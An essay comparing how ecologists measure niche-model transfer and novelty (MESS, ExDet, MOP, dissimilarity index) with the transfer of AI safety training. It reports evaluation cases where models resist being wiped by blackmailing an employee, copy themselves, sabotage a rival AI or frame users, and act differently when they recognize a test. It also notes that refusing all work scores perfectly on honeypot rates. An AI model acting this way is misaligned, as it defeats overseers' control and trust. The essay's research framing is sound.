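# Which Training Distributions Make Safety Behavior Transfer, and What Ecological Niche Models Teach About It

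## Niche models, safety training and the shared problem of transfer

A niche model, also known as a species distribution model, is a statistical model that relates the places where people have recorded a species to the environmental conditions there. Ecologists use the model to map where else the species could live. Often the map covers a region or a future climate from which they have no records. They then rely on transfer, which means using a trained model in places, times or situations that its training data did not sample.

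Developers of AI systems rely on transfer too. They train a language model (a system that learns to predict and produce text) to refuse harmful requests, be honest and accept human oversight, but they can only train it on a limited set of examples. People then use the model in situations that no example covered. Ecologists have studied their version of this problem for decades, while the most directly relevant experiments on safety training date from 2025 and 2026. The comparison between the fields is mostly an analogy, and it holds better for some parts of the problem than others.

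### From records to a map

Maxent is a common program for building niche models. The worked example in the American Museum of Natural History's *Maxent tutorial* (2017) uses the brown-throated three-toed sloth. The modeler starts with presence records, the coordinates of places where someone found a sloth. The first record in Lessons in Conservation's *A Brief Tutorial on Maxent* is at longitude −65.4 and latitude −10.3833, on Bolivia's northern border. The modeler also needs map layers of environmental variables, here climate, elevation and potential vegetation.

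Maxent takes the layers' values at every record and at a sample of background points from the same region. It then fits a response, a function that gives high suitability to conditions that are common at the records and rare in the background. Elith (2013), in *Predicting distributions of invasive species*, calls such models correlative because they capture the relationship between presence and conditions but not the biology that produces it.

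If temperature is the only variable, the response might be a bell curve. Escobar (2020), in *Ecological Niche Modeling*, notes that physiological experiments often find this shape, with survival and population growth highest at intermediate values. As an invented example, suppose suitability is exp(−(T − 26)²/18), which peaks at 26 °C. A map cell at 23 °C then scores 0.61, and a cell in the high Andes at 8 °C scores practically zero. Applying the function to every cell produces the map, which for the sloth shows the Amazon basin and Brazil's Atlantic Forest as suitable and the Andes as unsuitable.

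The modeler can also run the same function over central Africa, or over a forecast of the climate in 2080. It still returns a number, but the modeler can't tell from that number whether any record supports it.

### Fundamental, existing and realized niches

Transfer is easier to think about in environmental space, whose axes are conditions such as temperature and rainfall instead of positions on a map. Colwell and Rangel (2009), in *Hutchinson's duality*, credit the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson with formally separating this space from geographic space. At a given time, each place on the map corresponds to exactly one point in environmental space, but a point can match many places or none.

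Hutchinson's example was a lake with warm water above and cold water below. Algae of every size live in the warm layer, and only the smallest live in the cold one. One of the lake's algae eaters could also live on larger algae in cold water, a combination the lake doesn't have. An ecologist who studied only this lake would never find out about that part of the animal's niche.

Ecologists therefore distinguish several niches. The fundamental niche is all the conditions in which a species could maintain a population without immigration. The existing fundamental niche is the part of it whose conditions occur in the area under study. The realized niche is the part that the species occupies, given competitors, barriers and history. Soberón and Arroyo-Peña (2017), in *Are fundamental niches larger than the realized?*, write the relation as a nesting of sets:

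N_F ⊇ (N_F ∩ E) ⊇ N_R

Here N_F is the fundamental niche, E is the set of environments available in the region at the time, the overlap of N_F and E is the existing fundamental niche, and N_R is the realized niche.

The first link in this chain is true by definition, but species might occur outside their fundamental niche, so the two ecologists tested whether they do. For 105 species of reptiles and amphibians, they compared the lowest and highest temperatures the animals tolerate in physiological experiments with the mean temperatures at about 14,000 locations where the species had been recorded. About 86% of the records fell inside the limits. Of the 92 species with at least five records, 73 had more records inside than expected by chance. Most species occupied a span of only 2 to 10 °C, and many were absent from much of the available temperature range they could tolerate. The test covers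 only temperature, so a location could be within an animal's limits and still be too dry for it. Coarse climate averages also leave out the shade and burrows that a lizard uses, which probably explains some of the 14% of records outside the limits.

Presence records sample the realized niche, so an algorithm that reproduces them very faithfully may estimate the fundamental niche badly, as Soberón and Arroyo-Peña point out. This is a problem for transferring a niche model. For example, Elith describes how invasive species often persist in conditions they did not occupy in their native range, either because competitors or mountains kept them out or because those conditions did not exist there.

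Ecologists transfer models anyway, because the places where forecasts would be most useful often have no data. *Outstanding Challenges in the Transferability of Ecological Models* (Yates, Bouchet et al.) collects examples. Modelers have projected the Asian tiger mosquito's range onto every continent to find where it might invade, and routinely forecast how species will respond to a warmer climate. In the best-known success, transferred models predicted that the zebra mussel would establish itself in North America's Great Lakes, five years before anyone found it there. Nobody acted on the prediction, and the mussel now costs the region $20–100 million a year. Results for the cane toad in Australia are less reassuring. Elith et al. (2010) compared several models of its potential range, which broadly agreed about the east and north of the country but disagreed about the south.

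### How developers train safety into a language model

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of general text, a stage called pretraining. This gives the model a pretraining prior, which is the behavior it has learned to predict for an AI from that text, including science fiction. Safety training comes next, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, combines three methods.

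One is training on demonstrations, in which developers assemble conversations where the assistant replies well and train the model to produce such replies. Claude writes much of this material. In one version, the developers add instructions that encourage careful ethical reasoning, let the model answer, and delete the instructions before training, so that the model learns to give the same kind of answer without them.

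In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The grade can come from a preference model, a second model that predicts which reply people would prefer. In a typical safety exercise, the user's message contains a harmful request or an attempt to trick the model into fulfilling one.

In the remaining method, developers generate synthetic documents that resemble pretraining material, such as blog posts, podcast transcripts and stories about AIs that behave well, and train the model on them before the demonstrations. Much of this text discusses Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants the model to think and behave. To keep the documents varied, Claude lists about a hundred document types, splits them into several thousand subtypes, and then drafts the texts. The largest collection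 in the experiments had more than 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Training on these documents changes the pretraining prior directly, whereas demonstrations show the assistant in conversation.

The prompts, documents, environments and rewards that teach a model safe behavior make up its safety training distribution. Nearly all the safety data for Anthropic's Claude 4 models was ordinary chat, which had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with. But Claude 4 also worked as an agent, calling software tools and acting over many steps, and it sometimes behaved very badly in test scenarios of that kind. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this largely to the gap in the safety data.

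*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) examines how wide such a gap can be. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young mainly criticize safety tests that describe a situation in a paragraph and ask the model what it would do. An agent built on the same model differs in its inputs, available actions, interaction with an environment and internal processing. In their example, a model is about to be replaced. In the questionnaire, the model is told this outright and asked whether it would secretly copy itself. The agent instead receives one cheerful email announcing tomorrow's update, mixed in with lunch plans, a fire safety policy and office gossip. Nobody asks the agent anything, so it would have to notice for itself that there was a decision to make. They argue that alignment training has the same structural problem. They call their evidence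 preliminary, but the Claude 4 experience fits the argument well.

### The agentic-misalignment evaluation

The test scenarios that exposed the problem are honeypots, which offer a model a tempting way to misbehave. Anthropic released the first version alongside Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In the blackmail scenario, the model works as an email assistant at a fictional company and has a goal, such as serving American interests. The emails show that an employee named Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the model with the approval of the company's leadership. The model can let the wipe go ahead, object openly, or threaten to expose the affair.

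Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report published with that model, describes two added test scenarios, one in which the model can sabotage a competing AI's research and another in which it can frame a user for serious crimes to gain wealth or power. The usual score is the misalignment rate, the share of runs in which the model takes the harmful option. Models from several companies, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were surprisingly willing to blackmail.

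Claude Sonnet 4.5 took deceptive actions in only two of about 52,000 prompts. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic had trained the model on synthetic scenarios much like the test. The prompts are also variations on a few basic plots, so their number overstates the test's variety. In environmental space they would form a few dense clusters, like thousands of sloth records from the same three valleys. Anthropic later declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a version of the suite. According to that model's system card, as quoted by Simon Willison, this was because the scenarios were many variants of three cores and the model often remarked that it was being tested.

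### When the inputs change and when the right response changes

A trained model can fail in a new setting for two reasons. In an input shift, the mix of conditions changes, but the correct output for any given conditions stays the same. In a relationship shift, the correct output for the same conditions changes. Yates and colleagues list both among the influences on transferred predictions, calling them environmental dissimilarity and nonstationarity, respectively.

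Applying a sloth model to a climate hotter than any in its records is an input shift. If the climate is familiar but a predator has vanished, or the animals have evolved a new tolerance (which Elith mentions as a complication for invasive species), the model's old curve is wrong even at temperatures with plenty of records.

The move from chat to tool use is mostly an input shift, since blackmail is as wrong in an email as in a conversation. A relationship shift can occur when an agent is told to scan a company's network for weaknesses. Two companies may give identical instructions when only one has authorized the scan. More examples of scan requests will not help the agent tell which case it is in, but a record of the authorization would, just as a map of predators would fix the sloth model. So part of what looks like a changed relationship is a missing variable, and whether a shift counts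 as an input shift or a relationship shift depends on what the modeler has measured.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the true skill statistic

Ecologists usually score a niche model against places where they know whether the species is present. *Potential Effects of Climate Change*, a study of evergreen plants in Korea, gives the standard definitions. Sensitivity is the proportion of observed presences that the model predicts correctly, and specificity is the same proportion for observed absences. The true skill statistic, or TSS, is sensitivity + specificity − 1.

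Suppose surveyors visit 100 sites and find sloths at 40 of them. The model correctly predicts presence at 34 of the 40 and absence at 45 of the other 60. Sensitivity is 34/40 = 0.85, specificity is 45/60 = 0.75, and TSS is 0.85 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.60. A perfect model scores 1. A model that predicts sloths everywhere has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its TSS is 0. Accuracy can hide this failure. If only 5 of the 100 sites had sloths, a model that predicted none anywhere would be right 95% of the time, but its TSS would still be 0.

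TSS appealed to researchers partly because Allouche and colleagues found in 2006 that it does not depend on prevalence, the share of sites where the species occurs. Somodi, Lepesi and Botta‐Dukát questioned this in *Prevalence dependence in model goodness measures* (2017), so comparisons between common and rare species need some care. TSS is still in regular use, for example in *Impact of an Updated Climate Database on Model Performance and Niche Variability* (June 2026).

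The same count works for safety behavior if harmful requests that the model should refuse replace the 40 occupied sites, and harmless requests that it should answer replace the 60 empty ones. A model that refuses everything gets a TSS of 0, as it should. Every honeypot scenario calls for restraint, so the honeypot misalignment rate measures only sensitivity, and a rate of 5% means a sensitivity of 0.95. Because the rate leaves out specificity, a model that declined to do any work would get a perfect score.

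### Where the two problems correspond

In the table below, the language model corresponds to the niche model, and the contexts that require a particular safe behavior correspond to the niche.

| Niche modeling | Safety training | Closeness of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration data: records and the environments at them | Safety training distribution | Close, but developers write most of theirs |
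| Environmental space: temperature, rainfall and so on | Features of the deployment context: tools, autonomy, language, stakes | Loose; no agreed list of axes |
| Fundamental niche | All contexts that call for the safe behavior | Loose; people decide what counts as safe |
| Existing fundamental niche | Those contexts that occur in present use | Fairly close |
| Realized niche, as the records sample it | Those contexts that appear in the training examples | Loose; nothing plays the part of a competitor |
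| New region or future climate | New deployment context | Close |
| Shape of the fitted curve beyond the data | Pretraining prior | Loose; the prior has content of its own |
| Evolved tolerance, lost predator | Changed authorization, facts or rules | Fairly close |
| Sensitivity and specificity | Harmful requests refused, harmless ones answered | Close |

The biggest difference between the two fields favors developers, who can largely choose which situations their training data covers. Ecologists often have to use records that others collected opportunistically, and they can rarely run tests such as moving sloths to a mountainside. Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of new scenarios, and they added tool definitions to old training prompts without changing the users' requests. This freedom also makes it easy to train on data very close to the test, which inflates the score.

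Language is also far harder to describe than climate. The reptile study used one variable, and the sloth example uses a few kinds of map layer. Nobody has a comparable list for prompts, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young observe that an agent may act on a decisive fact that no input states outright. Whether a new context is "inside" the training range therefore depends on which features someone chose to measure.

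The last mismatch has no ecological counterpart, because a language model can represent that it is being tested and a niche model has no such variable. Anthropic found that internal features associated with fake or suspicious content grew stronger during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training, and that suppressing such representations could raise the rate of misbehavior. A model may therefore score well in an artificial scenario partly because it recognizes that the scenario is artificial.

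A limited literature search found no study that applies ecologists' transfer methods to safety training. *LD-SDM* (2023) does the reverse, using a language model to represent species so that a distribution model can map even species missing from its training data. The closest AI work found was *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026), which trains models on trick questions and examines when the benefit should carry over to safety prompts in unfamiliar wording. Its analysis separates a prompt's meaning from its surface form and measures the direction of surface variation that the training covered least. If a new wording overlaps little with what the training covered, the analysis concludes that the training data does not guarantee the benefit, much as an ecologist would say of predictions for a climate outside the records. The result holds for a simplified linear stand-in for a language model and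 assumes that the training improves the model's grasp of meaning.

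## How ecologists measure the novelty of an environment

Before ecologists trust a model's map of a new region, they can check how far the region's conditions lie from the calibration (training) data. They need a separate measure for this because the model's own output gives little sign of it. Modelers often treat disagreement among the trees of a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, as a measure of uncertainty. But in an example from Meyer and Pebesma (2020), *Predicting into unknown space*, this disagreement stayed constant beyond the edge of the data, however far away the new conditions were. Comparing several kinds of model doesn't solve the problem either, because they can all be wrong in the same way (Elith, Kearney and Phillips 2010, *The art of modelling range-shifting species*).

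Four widely used measures of novelty are the multivariate environmental similarity surface (MESS), ExDet, mobility-oriented parity and the dissimilarity index. Ecologists developed and tested them on environmental data, not language models.

### Strict extrapolation and novel combinations

*Assessing climate niche similarity between persian fallow deer (Dama mesopotamica) areas* (Rahimi, Dong and Ahmadzadeh, 2024) defines two ways in which new conditions can be unfamiliar. In strict extrapolation, at least one variable lies outside its range in the training data. In a novel combination, every variable lies within its range, but the values never occurred together in the training data.

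To see the difference, suppose a modeler has 100 training points from one region. Temperatures range from 5 to 25 °C (mean 15, standard deviation 5), and yearly rainfall ranges from 500 to 1,500 mm (mean 1,000, standard deviation 250). The correlation between the two is −0.8, so warmer places tend to be drier. On a graph of rainfall against temperature, the points fill a narrow, tilted ellipse fairly evenly.

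The modeler wants predictions for two sites:

- The hot, dry site has 27 °C and 600 mm. It is 2 °C warmer than any training point, so predicting there is strict extrapolation.
- The hot, wet site has 24 °C and 1,425 mm. That is 1.8 standard deviations above the mean temperature and 1.7 above the mean rainfall, and both values are within range. But training points near 24 °C all have less than about 770 mm of rain, so this is a novel combination.

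If each variable is measured in standard deviations, the straight-line distance from the ellipse is about 0.4 units for the hot, dry site and 1.6 for the hot, wet site. The hot, wet site is therefore about four times as far from the training data, even though it is within the range of both variables.

### The multivariate environmental similarity surface

Elith and colleagues wanted to know where their cane toad models were extrapolating. They programmed MESS for this purpose and added it to Maxent. It compares a site with a reference set of points, usually the training data, one variable at a time. For each variable, the program takes the lowest and highest reference values (min and max), the value at the site (p), and the percentage of reference points with a value lower than the site's (f). The score has four cases:

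| Position of the site's value | Score for that variable |
|---|---|
| No reference point is lower (f = 0) | 100 × (p − min) / (max − min) |
| Lower half of the reference points (0 < f ≤ 50) | 2 × f |
| Upper half of the reference points (50 < f < 100) | 2 × (100 − f) |
| Every reference point is lower (f = 100) | 100 × (max − p) / (max − min) |

A value at the median scores 100, and the score falls toward 0 as the value approaches either end of the range. A value outside the range gets a negative score, equal in size to its distance past the edge as a percentage of the range. A site's MESS value is its lowest score on any variable, and the program also maps which variable produced it.

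For the hot, dry site, the temperature score is 100 × (25 − 27) / (25 − 5) = −10. If 5 of the 100 training points are drier than 600 mm, the rainfall score is 2 × 5 = 10. The MESS value is the lower of the two, −10, which correctly marks the site as outside the training range for temperature.

Suppose 2 training points are warmer than the hot, wet site and 3 are wetter. Then f is 98 for temperature and 97 for rainfall, the scores are 4 and 6, and MESS is the lower of the two, 4. The site passes because MESS is positive. The low value is a mild warning, since unusual environments within the range get lower scores than common ones (van Breugel 2013, *r.mess*). But the warning is only about temperature. A site with 24 °C and 600 mm of rain, which is typical of the hot places in training, also gets a 4.

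Elith and colleagues acknowledge that MESS can't detect changes in the correlations between variables, and they recommend testing for these separately. In Australia, for example, the driest months fall in winter in the north and in summer in the south, so correlations among seasonal climate variables can differ greatly between the two regions, even where each variable has a familiar value.

The result also depends on the reference set. GRASS GIS's *r.mess*, a later manual for van Breugel's mapping tool, compares Kenya and Uganda with their own protected areas. The protected areas cover most of the region's variation in temperature and rainfall, and the conditions they lack occur in northern Kenya. If the whole region were the reference set, northern Kenya would not be novel.

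Elith and colleagues tried three reference sets for the cane toad. Each combined the toad records with other locations: places where surveyors had found no toads, background points from all the land the toads could have reached, or background points from all of Australia. Every prediction required some extrapolation. The extrapolation was most extreme with the survey data, which covered the smallest area, and in climate change scenarios.

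Adding background points can make an unstudied region look familiar. The toad data had no records from the far north of the Northern Territory, probably because surveyors had never looked there. Local knowledge suggests that toads do live there. But with background points in the region, the model was fitted as if the hot, humid north were available to toads and they did not use it. MESS can't reveal this mistake, because it includes every background point in its reference data, whether or not anyone checked the place for toads.

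### ExDet

Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014), in *Here be dragons*, developed ExDet, short for extrapolation detection, to find both strict extrapolation and novel combinations. Bouchet, in *R/ExDet.R*, gives the arithmetic as computer code. It begins with the range of each variable:

NT1 = Σ min(p − min, max − p, 0) / (max − min)

The "min" before the parentheses means the smallest of the three quantities. A variable contributes 0 if it is within its range and a negative number if it is outside. For the hot, dry site, temperature contributes (25 − 27) / 20 = −0.1 and rainfall contributes 0, so NT1 is −0.1, which is the MESS result without the factor of 100.

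The two measures differ when several variables are out of range, because ExDet adds up how far each one falls outside its range, while MESS keeps only the largest departure. A site with 27 °C and 1,600 mm exceeds both ranges by a tenth of their width. Its NT1 is −0.2, but its MESS is still −10. According to the documentation for GRASS GIS's *r.exdet*, the advantage of NT1 is that it accounts for all variables.

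If NT1 is 0, every variable is within its range, and the program looks for a novel combination. It uses the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the mean of the training data after allowing for the variables' spread and correlation. Bartley, Hanks and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and characterizing extrapolation in multivariate response data*, write it as

D² = (x − x̄) Σ̂⁻¹ (x − x̄)′

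where x is the site's list of values, x̄ is the list of training means, and Σ̂ is the training data's covariance matrix, which records how much each variable varies and how each pair varies together. With two variables whose values are z₁ and z₂ standard deviations from their means and whose correlation is ρ, this becomes

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

For the hot, wet site, D² = (3.24 + 4.90 + 2.89) / 0.36 ≈ 30.6. If the training data were normally distributed, about one point in 4.5 million would have a squared distance above this. If rainfall were 1.7 standard deviations below the mean, the middle term would change sign and D² would be 3.4. Each variable would be as far from its own mean as before, but the combination would be less unusual because hot places in the training data are usually dry.

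ExDet divides the site's value by the largest one in the training data:

NT2 = D²(site) / max D²(training points)

For points that evenly fill an ellipse, the largest squared distance is about 4, so the hot, wet site gets 30.6 / 4 ≈ 7.7. Values from 0 to 1 count as familiar, and values above 1 indicate a novel combination. Bouchet's code uses squared distances in this ratio. Unsquared distances would give the site about 2.8, but the cutoff at 1 would still mark the same sites as novel.

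This cutoff has a justification in linear regression. Bartley and colleagues show that squared Mahalanobis distance increases with leverage, which determines how uncertain a regression's prediction is at a given point. An NT2 above 1 therefore means that a linear regression on the same variables would be less certain at the site than at any of its training points. This is not guaranteed for more flexible models.

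ExDet also reports the most influential variable. For a novel combination, this is the variable whose removal reduces the Mahalanobis distance by the largest percentage.

The two halves of the ExDet scale don't form a single ranking. The hot, dry site scores −0.1 and the hot, wet site scores 7.7, but we can't tell from these scores which is more novel. Their squared Mahalanobis distances, 6.0 and 30.6, would rank the hot, wet site as more novel, but the program computes the distance ratio only for sites that fall within the range of every variable.

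A single odd training point can also raise the cutoff. In a data set so large that one record hardly changes the means and correlations, a mistyped record might have a squared distance of 35. The hot, wet site would then score 30.6 / 35 ≈ 0.87 and pass. Bartley and colleagues consider cutoffs based on quantiles as well as on the maximum. A quantile cutoff would depend less on any one record.

A gap in the middle of the data is another problem for ExDet, and also for MESS. Suppose that half the training points have temperatures from 5 to 10 °C and the other half from 20 to 25 °C. A site at 15 °C is at least 5 °C from every training point, but both methods give it the most familiar value possible. Its Mahalanobis distance is 0 because it is at the mean, and its MESS score is 100 because half the points are colder.

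ExDet can still help ecologists interpret a failed transfer. In *Intraspecific Niche Evolution in a Drought Deciduous Shrub*, Pennartz, Tanner and Clayton (2026) studied whether the climatic niches of whitebrush's separate North and South American populations had diverged. A model of one population might fail on the other continent because the plants had adapted differently or because the climate there was new to the model, so the researchers mapped the novel climates with ExDet before transferring the models.

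### Mobility-oriented parity

Owens and colleagues proposed mobility-oriented parity, or MOP, in 2013. It compares a site with the training points most like it instead of with the center or the edges of the whole data set. The program computes the distance from the site to every calibration point in environmental space, keeps the nearest few percent, and averages them:

d(site) = (1/k) × (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ)

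Here d₁ to dₖ are the distances to the k nearest training points. With 100 training points and the common choice of 5%, k is 5. In the example with the temperature gap, the five points nearest the 15 °C site are all at least 5 °C away from it, so MOP gives the site a large distance, while MESS and ExDet do not flag it.

Software often converts the distance to a similarity between 0 and 1. Rahimi and colleagues describe 1 as conditions identical to those in the reference area and 0 as strict extrapolation, with at least one variable out of range. The hot, dry site therefore gets 0, although it is only slightly beyond the data. The hot, wet site gets a low similarity but not 0, because both its values are within range. A map that marks only the zeros would omit it, so a modeler looking for novel combinations also has to check the low values, and MOP doesn't define a cutoff for them.

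Ng'eno, Nuñez-Penichet and colleagues (2025), in *Potential distribution of Aedes vittatus as an invasive species in North America*, used MOP to study a mosquito native to Africa and Asia that recently appeared in Cuba and the Dominican Republic. It can transmit yellow fever, Zika, chikungunya and dengue. They calibrated models mainly on the Eastern Hemisphere, compared each place in the Americas with the nearest 5% of background points, and treated zero similarity as a warning that a prediction rested entirely on extrapolation. They found conditions outside the training range in Mexico, Arizona and Louisiana. The predicted distribution changed little when they prevented or restricted extrapolation, so the main conclusions didn't depend much on those places.

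Their variables were principal components, which combine the original climate variables into new axes that are uncorrelated in the training data. Using these axes can turn a novel combination into strict extrapolation. In the invented region, one such axis is the sum of the two standardized values. Hot places are dry and cool places are wet, so the sums in training stay between about −1.26 and 1.26. The hot, wet site has a sum of 1.8 + 1.7 = 3.5. Its MESS score on this axis would be about −88, compared with 4 on the original axes.

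### The dissimilarity index and area of applicability

MESS, ExDet and MOP in their standard forms give every variable an equal say, including variables that the model barely uses. Meyer and Pebesma's dissimilarity index takes the trained model into account. The calculation has four steps:

1. Standardize each variable by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation.
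2. Multiply each standardized variable by its importance in the model. For a random forest, this can be the rise in error when someone shuffles that variable's values at random.
3. Find the distance from the new site to the nearest training point in this stretched space, dₖ = minᵢ √(Σⱼ wⱼ²(zₖⱼ − zᵢⱼ)²), where wⱼ is the importance of variable j, and zₖⱼ and zᵢⱼ are its standardized values at site k and training point i.
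4. Divide by the average distance between all pairs of training points, d̄, to get DIₖ = dₖ / d̄.

An index of 0 means the site matches a training point exactly. An index above 1 means the site is farther from its nearest training point than training points are, on average, from each other.

In the invented region, if temperature and rainfall have equal weights and the training points densely fill an ellipse, the average distance between points is about 1.7 standard deviations. The index is then about 0.2 for the hot, dry site and 0.9 for the hot, wet one, which reverses the MESS ranking. If the model instead ignores rainfall, giving it a weight of 0, the index for the hot, wet site drops to about 0, because training includes other places at 24 °C. The index for the hot, dry site rises to about 0.35.

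This fairly describes what is new to a model that ignores rainfall, but it can mislead us about the species. Temperature and rainfall are strongly correlated in training, so a model can predict well from temperature alone and give rainfall almost no importance. The correlation no longer holds at the hot, wet site, so the model will predict whatever it learned from hot, dry places. If the species can't tolerate wet ground, the prediction will be wrong at a site that the index rates as familiar. Weighting by importance is therefore least safe when variables that were correlated in training no longer are, which is also when a check for novel combinations is most useful.

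Weighting the variables helped in Meyer and Pebesma's case study, which used a simulated response so that they knew the true value everywhere in Europe. The dissimilarity index had a correlation of 0.71 with the model's actual error with weighting and 0.62 without it. They admit that no formal statistical argument supports the weighting. A modified MESS that Petitpierre and Scherrer describe in *ecospat.mess* also accepts weights, so weighting isn't limited to the dissimilarity index. Meyer and Pebesma also discuss measuring distance within a neural network's internal representation of the variables, but this can't be applied to other kinds of model.

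Meyer and Pebesma use cross-validation to set a threshold for dissimilarity. The modeler splits the training data into groups called folds, tests on each fold a model trained on the others, and averages the results to get the measured test error. For each training point, Meyer and Pebesma compute the dissimilarity index to the nearest point in a different fold. These values measure how unfamiliar the test points were during cross-validation. The threshold is their 0.95 quantile, the value that 95% of them do not exceed. Sites with an index at or below the threshold belong to the area of applicability, where the measured error should hold on average.

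They chose the 0.95 quantile by experiment. They simulated 81 response variables from European climate data, drew random samples of 25, 50, 75 or 100 points, and repeated each combination three times, which gave 972 prediction tasks. They trained a random forest for each task and tried six quantiles from 0.25 to 1. At 0.95, the error inside the area of applicability differed from the cross-validation error by only 0.002 on average.

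In the case study, the model had 50 training points, a threshold of 0.59, and a cross-validation error of 0.08 on a response that ranged from 0 to 1. The true error was 0.07 inside the area of applicability and 0.38 outside it, in places such as the Alps and Norway's west coast.

The area of applicability depends on how the modeler forms the folds. Meyer and Pebesma also simulated 500 training points in 50 tight clusters. With random folds, nearly every test point had a close neighbor in training, so the measured error was only 0.021 and the area was small. When they left out whole clusters instead, the measured error rose to 0.039, but it applied to a considerably larger area. Each measured error was close to the true error within its own area (0.024 for random folds and 0.043 for whole clusters). A modeler who quoted the random-fold error for the larger area would understate the error there.

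These simulations favored the method because the response was a clear function of the climate variables, so most of the error came from gaps in the training data. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker link between the index and the error when the variables explain the response poorly. They recommend the 0.95 threshold but have reservations about it, because their simulations all had a similar design. The method's use of Euclidean distance is also a problem, because taking the logarithm of rainfall could change the area of applicability a great deal without changing a random forest's predictions.

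The index also relies on a single nearest training point, so a site next to one isolated record can get the same value as a site in the middle of hundreds. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with the local point density, which counts the training points within the threshold distance of the site. The software reports it alongside the index.

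### Choosing between the measures

The table compares the standard versions, with equal weights for the dissimilarity index in the two example columns.

| Measure | Detects novel combinations? | Weights variables by relevance? | Cutoff | Hot, dry site | Hot, wet site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MESS | No | No | Below 0, for strict extrapolation only | −10 | 4 |
| ExDet | Yes, if they break the overall correlations | No | Below 0 or above 1 | −0.1 | 7.7 |
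| Mobility-oriented parity | Yes, as low similarity | No | 0, for strict extrapolation only | 0 | Low, but above 0 |
| Dissimilarity index | Yes, if the variables matter to the model | Yes | Threshold from cross-validation | About 0.2 | About 0.9 |

MESS is the easiest measure to explain, and it identifies which variable makes an environment novel, which is useful when the modeler could collect more data or drop a variable. ExDet also does this for combinations of variables. Only MOP and the dissimilarity index detect gaps inside the data.

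The area of applicability has the most useful cutoff because it refers to a measured error. The cutoffs at 0 and 1 identify new conditions but don't show whether the model is still accurate enough there. However, the dissimilarity index has no separate rule for strict extrapolation, so a site slightly beyond the training range can fall inside the area of applicability. A modeler who knows that the species has a sharp physical limit just past that range would also want MESS or ExDet.

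Elith and colleagues suggest that modelers use a novelty map to hide predictions for novel places, treat the novelty value as a measure of uncertainty, or choose where to examine the model's behavior in detail. They did the last of these with the toad, looking for fitted curves that extended in biologically implausible ways. Meyer and Pebesma add that the map shows where new field samples would be most useful. Because the index uses the model only for its weights, a modeler can quickly test how a planned sample would enlarge the area of applicability.

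### Unfamiliar does not mean unsuitable

None of these measures predicts whether a species can live at a site. Rahimi and colleagues studied the Persian fallow deer, which had survived in one small area of southwestern Iran. In 1964 the authorities moved six of them to Dasht-e-Naz in the north. The climates around the two areas do not overlap, but the population at Dasht-e-Naz grew. Keepers feed the deer and protect them from predators, so this doesn't prove that they would thrive there in the wild, but it does show that an unfamiliar climate isn't necessarily fatal. Rahimi and colleagues therefore treat low similarity as a reason for caution, not as evidence that a place is unsuitable.

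A model's error doesn't necessarily rise with novelty. Meyer and Pebesma give a hypothetical example in which the dissimilarity index keeps rising beyond the last training point but the error doesn't, because the true response happens to stay close to the model's prediction. Novelty and error often rise together, as Qiao (2018) found in simulations with 11 modeling algorithms, but the modeler can't know in advance whether the error will stay low in a particular unfamiliar place.

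These measures compare only the variables that the modeler supplies, so a site can score as familiar even when something else about it has changed. For example, losing a predator can shift the relationship between those variables and where a species lives, but it doesn't change any site's score.

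## Applying novelty measures to the contexts of a language model

A niche modeler starts with axes that someone has already measured, such as temperature and rainfall, but a developer who wants to know how unfamiliar a deployment context is has to choose the axes first. One choice is a short list of named features: which tools the model has, how many steps it takes on its own, whether a person is watching, what language the user writes in, and how much harm a mistake could do. The other is the model's embedding of the text, a list of numbers, often thousands, that the model computes internally. Texts that the model treats as similar tend to have embeddings that are close together.

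Named features are easy to explain, and a developer who finds a gap in the training data knows what kind of data to add. But a list of named features leaves out whatever nobody thought of. Embeddings might capture some of that, although their axes have no names and the distances between embeddings may reflect topic or language more than safety.

### A short list of named features

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes limits on named conditions for agents built on language models. Its "operational design domain" is a certified set of conditions, and no guarantee holds outside it. The set depends on what the agent is permitted to do as well as what it is able to do. For example, a robot may be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor at an hour when hospital policy forbids it.

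Developers can measure some of these features in real use. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarizes a study in which agents were used mainly for software engineering and only a tiny fraction of their actions were irreversible. Data from ordinary use would therefore be scarcest for the actions where mistakes do the most harm.

Suppose the safety data contains tasks of 1 to 20 autonomous steps, and a customer deploys the model on tasks of 200 steps. The MESS score for this feature is 100 × (20 − 200) / (20 − 1) ≈ −947, and a negative score means strict extrapolation. The sign matters more than the size, which depends on how the developer scales the step count. On a logarithmic scale, the same gap scores about −77. The formula can't show which scale is better, because that depends on how the model's behavior changes over a long task.

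Suppose the safety data has 1,000 examples: 500 harmful requests in plain chat, 300 harmless tasks with tools, and 200 harmless chats. In deployment, someone sends a harmful request to a model with tools. The developer codes each feature as 0 or 1. Tools score 2 × (100 − 70) = 60, because 70% of the examples have none, and harmfulness scores 2 × 50 = 100. MESS is the lower of the two, 60. This is well above zero, so MESS treats the case as within the training range, even though no training example combines a harmful request with tools. ExDet does flag the combination as novel, because its squared Mahalanobis distance is 9.3, the largest in training is 4.0, and the ratio of 2.3 is above the cutoff of 1.

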